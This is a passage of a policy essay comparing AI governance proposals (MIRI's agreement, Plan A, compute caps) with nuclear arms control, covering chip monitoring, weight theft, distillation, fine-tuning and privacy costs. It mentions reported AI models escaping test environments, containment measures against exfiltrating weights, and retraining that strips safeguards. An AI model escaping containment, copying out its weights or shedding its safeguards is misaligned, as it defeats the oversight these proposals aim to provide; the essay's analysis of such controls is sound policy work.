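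That boundary will sometimes be hard to find. A group working on medical images might discover a cheaper way to train models of every kind. The agreement would require each country to have a secure channel for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. Officials could also interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that monitoring the most important people is practicable. They admit that a few researchers pursuing a different approach to AI on common hardware would be much harder to find, and that authoritarian governments could misuse the tracking.

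### Who would decide, and what would follow a violation

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which runs the agreement and can admit others. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which handles registers, inspections and technical rules. The body's director can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

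A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days, or for a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site. Once the council approves the inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search anyone who leaves. But approval takes consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious weakness in an agreement whose main purpose is to let those two countries check each other. They would have to rely instead on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the agreement promises asylum.

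If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the offender to give up chips or call for sanctions. A member can also act alone if it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. The "protective actions" it may take include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it should try sanctions and other pressure first, and it must explain publicly what it is doing and when it will stop. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action, possibly after the data centre has been destroyed. The NPT has no comparable clause, although Scher and colleagues note that states have attacked nuclear facilities anyway, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025.

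These powers also extend to countries outside the agreement. A member may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The drafters want to discourage members from doing what North Korea did when it left the NPT and kept its nuclear programme. They mention a stronger deterrent that they chose not to include, in which American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently. A similar idea is central to the AI Futures Project's plan.

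### Plan A: joint control and a date to aim for

Plan A is a year-by-year story in which America makes good decisions and other countries follow their own interests, even when that means cheating. Over a dozen supplements explain the details. The review *plan a by ai 2040*, which largely endorses Plan A's advice, places it halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by one of the contributors, describes how the plan works.

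The story begins in the late 2020s, after a series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it has lost control. It proposes a deal to China, which accepts partly because it prefers an enforced tie to losing the race. The deal is supposed to work even if both sides cheat as hard as they can.

First, the two governments would take joint control of new chips. They would instruct the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both countries would send auditors to the factories. Then they would trace existing chips, using sales records to find those in data centres too small to spot easily. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, the chips would go to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country's auditors would check that the other's sites have monitoring equipment installed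 and that nobody has tampered with it. According to Astral Codex Ten, this equipment doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to get ready.

Existing companies would keep training and selling models, as long as the models stayed below a capability ceiling. The United States and China would raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Other countries would join as observers with little say, in exchange for access to the models, some data centres and a share of the wealth.

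The timetable runs roughly as follows:

| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States and China make the deal and move chips to whitesites |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable models under a rising ceiling |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use these models for safety research |
| Around 2040 | If researchers are confident that AI systems share human aims, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons; superintelligence follows soon after |

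The pause in the mid-2030s depends on keeping the models contained, because nobody would yet be sure of their motives. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards would search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor the models. Astral Codex Ten gives this stage about ten years, which is longer than the time between the mid-2030s and 2040. The final date is meant to be flexible, though, and governments should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it.

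MIRI would halt development for as long as necessary, while the AI Futures Project thinks a very long halt is dangerous too, because arms control deals tend to collapse. New START expired in 2026, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal within three years of signing it. Better chips and algorithms would also make cheating easier. Someone might train a dangerous system on chips that inspectors never found, though the project expects that to take more than a decade. Plan A therefore aims to get the benefits of an agreement before it breaks down.

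The two designs also treat research in nearly opposite ways. MIRI's design would make it a crime to publish certain methods. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo lists "total research transparency" among Plan A's principles, together with a ban on letting AI systems speed up AI research explosively. Publishing lets rivals and the public see what each company is doing and judge the risks, but it also lets anyone with hidden chips read about the latest methods. Plan A tries to limit the damage by slowing improvements in algorithms, so that most progress comes from adding chips, which inspectors can count.

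Practical experience offers some support for publishing so much. The post *total research transparency would be nice* describes an attempt to assess the risks at AI companies with a questionnaire. The assessors could ask about specific worries, such as whether a model reasons in a form people can't read. But they couldn't make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of the training process, and had little chance of discovering a problem they hadn't already imagined.

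Adding chips while holding back algorithms creates what Forethought, a research organisation, calls the "dry tinder" problem in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the deal fails, both sides will have huge numbers of chips to race with, and superintelligence could arrive much faster than if they had never made the deal. Forethought points out that how serious this is depends on what you expect to happen without a deal. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled race is 99% likely to kill everyone has little to lose, but someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips would have slowed the race should be much more worried.

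Plan A would deter violations through "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the Cold War doctrine under which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive the response. Each country would be able to disable the other's AI chips, so a government that broke the deal would lose the chips it needed to benefit from doing so. Because the threat is so drastic, both sides would want a way to settle smaller disputes first. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for not providing one.

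### The pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a system that could stop dangerous training runs by cutting off their computing power. The system would combine technical limits in the chips, tracking of chips, components and users, and legal measures such as export controls, production caps and licences. The proposal is less specific about who would run the system than MIRI's articles are.

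One proposed agreement would require chips to contain tamper-proof caps on the number of operations they can perform. Some chips would also need an offline licence, which allows a set amount of work before the chip stops and its owner has to enter a new code from the regulator. The regulator could pause AI development by no longer issuing codes, without sending anyone to the data centre.

Current chips don't have secure versions of these features. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions strong enough to resist a capable government, and more time to install them. An owner could also decline to update older chips, which is one reason MIRI relies on physical inspection at first.

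| | MIRI agreement | Plan A | Pause button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; training runs above 10²² FLOP, with code and data | The location of AI chips; research findings, in public | Activities that need a licence |
| Counted | Chips, from the factory onwards; FLOP in each run | New chips at the factory; existing ones from sales records | Chips and components along the supply chain; operations, by the chips themselves |
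| Inspected | Chip factories, declared data centres, suspect sites and some research groups | Chip factories and whitesites, by both countries | Compliance with the limits, by independent checks |
| Forbidden | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; large upgrades to old models; some research | Models above the current capability ceiling; explosive AI-driven research | Runs above a compute cap; chip production above a quota |
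| Left alone | Small clusters and runs; research on particular uses | Commercial use of models below the ceiling | Computing within the cap |

### An order for 20,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in a member country orders 20,000 H100s. At the 2025 price they would cost about $625 million.

Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors track the chips from the start of production until the company installs them in a declared data centre. The sale has a presumption of approval because the buyer is in a member country. Its government gives at least 14 days' notice of the shipment, the Coalition Technical Body approves it, and inspectors may watch the transfer. Once installed, the chips appear in the next update of the national register. If ten arrive broken, the company can't throw them away or sell the parts. They count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction.

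The company can now use the cluster to run existing models. Suppose it also wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its government submits the training plans, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site examine the code and sign their approval. At 40% efficiency, the 20,000 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes about 17 hours.

A training run on a cluster this size would pass the reporting threshold after 21 minutes and the absolute limit after 35 hours. The IAEA assumes that a state would need at least a week to turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts, and it schedules inspections accordingly. Weekly visits to the cluster would be far too late to stop a forbidden run, which helps explain why MIRI wants continuous monitoring. Inspectors would have longer to stop a much larger run, since training the model of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy the whole cluster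 for about 130 days.

In Plan A, American and Chinese auditors follow the same order of chips out of the factory, and the manufacturer can ship it only to a licensed buyer. The chips go to a whitesite. If the site is in the United States, Chinese auditors check the monitoring equipment, and China can disable the chips if the deal collapses.

The company might then be allowed to do the 130-day run that MIRI would forbid, provided the finished model stays below the capability ceiling. It would publish its research, and customers around the world could use the model. But if nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, a licence granted on the first day can't guarantee that the model will stay under the ceiling. The two governments would have to test it repeatedly during the run and agree on when to stop.

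## The case that AI has too many routes to monitor

Each of these agreements assumes that somebody gathers a large number of chips and trains a model on them. A country that wants a bomb can't avoid the equivalent step of making, buying or stealing nuclear material. But someone who wants a capable AI model can train one, steal one, download one, teach a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, or improve an existing one. Only the first requires a frontier-scale training run.

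Nuclear accounting also works badly for something that can be copied. A thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, and an inspector has some chance of noticing. But when a thief copies a file of model weights, the developer still has the original, so the accounts still balance.

In the early 2010s, John McGinnis, a law professor, and James Miller, an economist, argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) would be much harder to detect than a nuclear programme because it needs far less infrastructure. Miller added that most countries might break a treaty because secret work would be easy. Others replied that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might pick up. This reply has proved more accurate for training, since frontier models now come from data centres that draw as much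 power as a town, but copying a trained model is as easy as ever.

### Two arguments against the nuclear model

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, gives a fuller version of the objection. It describes the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, in which a few countries control the materials and supply them to others for power stations but not for weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere, and the essay argues that AI has no such input.

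Chips come closest to nuclear material, and the essay acknowledges that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate their supply. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale despite American controls. Sastry and colleagues expect export controls to push Chinese firms into building substitutes, and the essay makes the same prediction, so it describes the dominance as temporary. It also points to better algorithms and to the money that companies make by getting their models to as many customers as possible.

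The essay disagrees with Sastry and colleagues less than it seems to. They call chips excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. The essay calls chips insufficiently excludable because governments can't reliably control who gets them. Both claims can be true, and the second depends partly on how many chips reach people whom governments tried to exclude.

Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who both work on nuclear policy, agree in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, also published in Russian by Minval Politika, that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI. They also make a different point, that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build AI for profit, faster than governments can regulate it.

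Most of their essay, though, is about the nuclear record, which they think AI writers present too favourably. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, combined with security guarantees. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and got it. On this reading, inspectors deserve only part of the credit, and an AI agency modelled on theirs would lack much of what made the original work. Panda and LaRoche also doubt that the public will demand strict oversight before AI causes a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Recent reports of models getting out of their test environments alarmed officials in Washington, but the incidents are remote from most people's lives and haven't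 caused large-scale harm.

Neither LaRoche nor Panda concludes that verification is pointless. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) calls the technical work on AI verification "sorely needed". In a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

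If nuclear controls leaked as badly as Panda and LaRoche say and still left only nine countries with the bomb, then leaky controls on chips might be worth having too. But nuclear history isn't enough to determine whether AI leaks so much faster that the comparison fails. That requires looking at the routes themselves.

### Stealing the weights

The 500-billion-weight model described earlier fits in a file of about one terabyte. Sending the file over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second would take a little over two hours. An intruder needs access to the machines that store or run the model, or help from an employee who has that access.

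A recent American prosecution shows how an insider can steal model weights, although the defendant took other secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year he had taken confidential files on the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train AI. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A terabyte of weights would have been harder to take this way, but a state's hackers would have better methods.

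Someone who steals a trained AI model avoids the limits on training, because they don't train anything. Chip tracking can catch them only once they run the copy, and the few dozen chips needed for that are easy to overlook.

Security at the developer, such as Plan A's very slow network connections, does bear on it. Sending a terabyte over thirty years means roughly 8 kilobits a second, or less than 200 words of text a second for all users together. A laboratory could accept that limit for a model it keeps for research, but a company with millions of paying customers couldn't, so the models that earn the most money will also be among the hardest to secure.

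### Downloading a published model

Anyone can download an open-weight model without having to steal it, and the developer can't see what people do with it afterward. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model of 117 billion weights designed to fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. MIRI would let owners keep a cluster of 16 such chips unregistered. The model is already trained, so its users have no training run to declare, and the file crosses borders without passing through customs. Publishing a model therefore gets around chip registers, training thresholds and export controls, but only for the models that developers choose to publish.

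How much this matters depends on how far published models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had taken about three months on average to catch up with the leading closed model, judged by a combined index of benchmarks. A year earlier it had put the gap at around a year. Such estimates shift with each big release and with the tests chosen. The gap can also be larger in the skills that worry governments than on public benchmarks. When the US government's AI testing centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found them well behind the best American models on software engineering and cyber tasks.

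Even so, a lag of months is short by the standards of arms control. AI Frontiers argues that if the followers' open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals, and military work such as intelligence and logistics, states will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips. An inspector could then watch every large data centre and still miss most of the important uses.

Governments could forbid new releases, as Plan A would, but the ban would do nothing about the files already on people's drives.

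### Imitating another model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer of the weaker model (the student) sends the stronger one (the teacher) many questions and collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. The student then trains on this collection as it would on any text. The student's developer needs only a customer account, not access to the teacher's weights.

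Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, at Stanford and elsewhere, showed in early 2025 that improving a model's reasoning can take little data and computing power. They collected 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with worked reasoning from a Google model. They then used this set to train an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has 32 billion weights. On a set of hard competition problems, the model's score rose from about 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

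At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that is about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of MIRI's reporting threshold, on a cluster exactly at the limit for registration. No proposed monitoring system would detect it. The gain was narrow, however, because a thousand examples taught the model to make better use of mathematics it had largely learned already. There is no reason to think they would have made it good at biology.

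Companies can do the same on an industrial scale. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter chip controls against China, so it isn't neutral. But the accusation is plausible because the method takes little computation. If each exchange came to 2,000 fragments of text, they would total 32 billion fragments, and training a 500-billion-weight student on them once would take about 10²³ FLOP, or 1/900 of the computation used for the student's basic training.

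A run of that size would have to be reported under MIRI's agreement, but distillation still gets around the protections on the teacher model. The guards, the throttled connections and the chip register don't stop anyone from asking the model questions, because answering them is its purpose. On the teacher's side, the work runs on declared chips and looks like ordinary business. The developer can look for suspicious patterns among its customers, which is how Anthropic says it found the accounts, but treaty inspectors can't see customer activity in the same way.

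### Training an existing model further

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can add further rounds of training, whether they trained the original or downloaded it.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a well-documented example. DeepSeek built it from its own V3 model, which had taken nearly 2.8 million chip-hours to train. The company later reported that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% as many. R1 scored about 80% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 39% for V3. Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, others could train the model further without its permission or help. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity had done so to make the model answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

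At 40% efficiency, 147,000 chip-hours come to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. An agreement that only banned new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would allow that. MIRI's drafters anticipated this, and their separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for old models would narrowly catch a repeat of R1. But the true figure may fall below that limit, since chips usually run well below 40% efficiency while a model is generating its attempts.

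Further training can also strip out a model's safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried this on the model, training it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. This is one company's test of its own product, but it suggests that a modest amount of further training couldn't turn a mid-range open model into a leading one at the time. The test is weaker evidence about future base models, which will start from a higher level.

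### Power by degrees, and uses that are nearly all lawful

The routes would matter less if everyone could agree on what inspectors are trying to prevent. That is simple with nuclear weapons because, as AI Frontiers observes, even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, so a state either has the bomb or doesn't. AI is more like engines or electricity, in that a better version gives more advantage but an older one still gives some.

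The IAEA can define a significant quantity because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, but there is no comparable minimum for compute. A model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP will be nearly as good as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴, yet MIRI's agreement would allow the first, after approval, and treat the second as an attempt to build superintelligence. A threshold can still be useful, as a speed limit is, but governments will always be able to argue for moving it. Supporters of monitoring can take some comfort that a small violation should bring only a small advantage.

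The AI Frontiers essay allows one exception. Superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting lead, which would make AI an all-or-nothing matter, but the essay calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. MIRI and the AI Futures Project expect such a lead. Much of the disagreement over the nuclear comparison is about that forecast, which the history of nuclear material can't settle.

The other difference is that reactor fuel needs more work before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can look for that work, whereas a model can be misused as it is. The same weights that help a company find security flaws in its own software can help an attacker find them in someone else's, and the two uses may look identical from inside the data centre. AI Frontiers adds that knowledge has always carried this risk, since having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet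 nobody regulates doctorates like weapons.

The essay therefore suggests relying instead on bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization or the US Food and Drug Administration. That seems sensible for most uses of AI. But airlines and drug companies apply for approval because they want to sell something. A standards body has no way to find a secret government laboratory, so the suggestion doesn't help anyone whose main fear is a secret race.

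### Most routes begin with somebody's large training run

Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that four of the five routes (stealing, downloading, imitating or improving a model) need a model that someone has already trained. The 26-minute run on 16 chips worked because Alibaba had already trained the underlying model on some 18 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 350,000 times as much as the 26-minute run. Google's model, which served as the teacher, had also needed a large training run.

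So a limit on the largest training runs would also limit what the cheaper routes can reach. If the United States and China both stopped at some level, thieves and imitators could catch up to it but would have trouble getting much beyond it without big clusters of their own. How much trouble depends on how far algorithms improve and how well training can be spread across many small sites.

Even after copying a model, a government that wants to run millions of copies to write software or analyse intercepted messages needs a great many chips, and a stock that size is hard to hide. Anthropic argued, based on the accounts it exposed, that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

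### Restricting the model itself: Claude Fable 5

Governments can also regulate models directly, without counting chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the largest closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

The Trump administration went further a year later, on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for everybody, presumably because it couldn't tell which customers were foreign.

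The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

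The restriction lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the time working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

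A government identified a model it considered dangerous, and the model was unavailable worldwide by the end of the same day. Regulators could not have acted so fast using a chip register. The order worked because Fable 5 ran on computers under Anthropic's control and customers only sent it requests. Had Anthropic published the weights, the Commerce Department could not have cut off access by sending a letter to one company. Justin Sherman (2026) argues more generally, in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

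The order also did nothing to reassure anyone abroad. A Chinese official could see that the public service was offline, but not whether American agencies or Anthropic's American staff were still using the model. And the order couldn't recall answers customers had already collected, which a competitor could keep using to train a student model.

Monitoring chips is useful despite this objection, because new capabilities at the frontier still come from very large training runs. Governments that can see and limit those runs can delay the day when a dangerous capability first exists. The objection does show that monitoring could not then contain the capability in the way that safeguards try to contain plutonium. Once one developer has trained such a model, its spread depends on how well that developer guards the weights, whom it accepts as customers and whether it publishes, and inspectors cannot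 learn any of this by counting chips. An agreement would need rules for all three before the model was finished.

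## The case that the monitoring would cost too much privacy and freedom

Rules about who may hold, use or publish a model intrude more on people's lives than counting chips does. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about dangerous technologies in general, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if an invention ever lets small groups cause mass destruction with common materials, only near-total surveillance could reliably stop them. He called his example of such surveillance a "high-tech panopticon". In 2026, critics of Plan A used nearly the same words about a register of AI chips.

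### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins by imagining that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a bomb with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. The US government could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but somebody would guess or leak the secret, and people would hide some of the materials. After a few bombs went off, governments would turn to informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring. Governments never had to do this because a real nuclear bomb takes kilograms of material that is very hard to make.

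Bostrom's hypothesis is that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states get far better at preventive policing and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks nobody should feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it's true.

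Ordinary policing deters most people and catches some of the others afterwards. That isn't enough if each successful attack destroys a city and the attackers don't care about getting caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, and if police stopped 99% of them, the rest would still destroy more than 80 cities.

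In Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other safeguards provide oversight of the officers. Bostrom estimates that if the tag cost $140 per person per year, supplying the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output.

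Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million people worldwide, about a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

Bostrom gives no verdict on whether anyone should build a surveillance system on this scale. It could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and people who think they are always on the record might stop saying anything unconventional. (Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier give a similar warning about surveillance that uses AI, in an op-ed summarised in Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026).) A government could build the system in advance and leave it switched off, since a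 dangerous discovery might leave only days to react, but Bostrom concedes that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, but admits it's unclear how well this would work in practice.

Some critics dispute the danger itself. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm with guns, germs or hacking. He also thinks that planning around extreme and very unlikely scenarios tends to produce bad policy. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. The exact share matters a lot, because if it were one in a billion, there would be only eight such people and ordinary intelligence work might find them. *Enlightenment Values in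 a Vulnerable World* treated the panopticon as Bostrom's solution to everything, but its author accepted a reader's correction that Bostrom offers only one reason in its favour, to be weighed against others.

Two ideas in Bostrom's paper are more useful for AI than the freedom tag, the surveillance device he imagines everyone wearing. First, Bostrom thinks restricting materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are everywhere. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of expensive chips, so at present it resembles the real atomic bomb much more than the imaginary one that anyone could make from common materials. Second, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. MIRI's agreement would similarly have owners of small clusters use their chips remotely in a monitored data centre.

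Bostrom also distinguishes between dangers posed by individuals and those posed by states. When rival governments have strong reasons to strike first, watching their citizens does little good, and he thinks it could make war worse by strengthening the states that fight. He lists AI among the technologies that might create this kind of danger. A deal between the United States and China on large data centres is meant to address it. Surveillance of individuals becomes relevant only if a small group could build or misuse a dangerous model without a large data centre.

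### Five levels of monitoring

The existing proposals cover much more than factories and much less than everyone's necks.

| Level | Who comes under watch | What goes on record | What could leak or invite abuse | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | A few manufacturers and their buyers | Output, serial numbers, shipments | Production methods, customer lists | MIRI, Plan A, the pause button |
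| Data centres | Owners of large clusters | Chips, power use, network traffic, training runs | Trade and military secrets, customers' data | MIRI, Plan A |
| Cloud customers | Anyone who rents computing power or uses AI on it | Identity, payment, amount of use, possibly content | Business plans, political work, private questions | US Commerce Department for identity; Plan A for access to content, according to a critic |
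| Researchers | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | Employers, projects, interviews | Unpublished ideas, lists of people to pressure | MIRI |
| Personal devices | Nearly everyone | Nothing under present proposals | Loss of control over one's own computer | Plan A, as a later option, through limits on production or on the chips |

Inspecting chip factories barely affects anyone's private life. The manufacturers have valuable secrets, but they're large companies with lawyers who can protect their interests, and an inspector only needs to count boxes of identical goods.

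Data centres are more sensitive than nuclear sites because they process other people's work. A bank's records, a hospital's scans and a newspaper's unpublished articles may all pass through the same chips. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that countries would have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Engineers are still trying to develop checks that confirm what a chip is doing without revealing the data.

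The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that Plan A would place nearly all AI use in data centres where governments could read it as plain text by tapping the optical cables. The plan forecasts that most of the economy will run on AI by then, so a government with access to the taps could watch a company design a product or a candidate plan a campaign.

Plan A provides for "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no record of what people ask. But according to the critique, consumers could get this in full on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion would have none. At that upper limit, full privacy would apply to about one-millionth of the computing power.

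That would still let individuals ask a few private questions. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s running a 500-billion-weight model could produce about 430 fragments of text per day for every person on Earth. But anyone who ran a business or a campaign with AI would leave records. The critique adds that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop a country from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to make governments keep the privacy promise. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives.

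Cloud companies could also record who their customers are without reading their work. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, including names, addresses and means of payment. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalised the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

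A reporting threshold can spare small customers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs at least $100 million. At that price, a run at MIRI's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP would cost about $10,000, so providers could ignore anyone who spends much less. But a developer might split the work among many small accounts, as money launderers split deposits. To catch that, providers would have to pool their records, including those of a great many people who have done nothing unusual.

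Researchers would face more personal scrutiny. Scher and colleagues propose using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to detect banned research, though they intend the methods to be non-invasive. The list of approved training methods would also help, since an unfamiliar algorithm in a permitted training run would be evidence of banned research. A researcher who refused an interview or suddenly stopped publishing for innocent reasons might come under suspicion. In a country that already persecutes dissidents, the secret police could also use a list of what every AI specialist is working on.

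None of the main proposals would have inspectors look inside phones or laptops. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively and consider such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable."

### The dispute over Plan A

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many of the objections that followed the plan's release in July 2026. The writer Ramez Naam argued that its restrictions violate "at minimum the spirit" of the American constitution's guarantees of free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. He accepted that the plan was meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but called its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Naam favours outside audits of AI companies and thinks runaway AI is a made-up threat. A reader on the AI Futures Project's own blog called the plan "an unprecedented intrusion".

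Zvi answers that limits on the use of chips are nothing like the dictatorships of the twentieth century. He also thinks Naam is comparing Plan A with a world in which AI races ahead and nothing goes badly wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the disagreement is mainly about the forecast. He would side with the detractors if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if superintelligence were coming by 2030. He says he doesn't know which to expect.

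Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, replied to the charge of a "global panopticon" in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares the chip rules with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections. Each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors in the state can consult. The rules annoy doctors and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and few people feel the rules make them live under tyranny. Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories, owned by bigger companies.

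He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries, ranked by regulatory burden, to about the 95th percentile. The three estimates in a footnote differ widely. His own was a rise from the 40th percentile to the 75th, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the third came from an AI model, Claude Fable.

The comparison with medicines is convincing for factories and warehouses but less reassuring for patients' prescription records. Oregon's law required the police to get a court order before searching the state's prescription database, but the federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records with subpoenas it issued itself. A district court ruled in 2014 that the agency needed a warrant, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2017. The database holds only the drug, the dose and the names of the patient and doctor, whereas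 an equivalent record of AI use could contain everything a person had asked.

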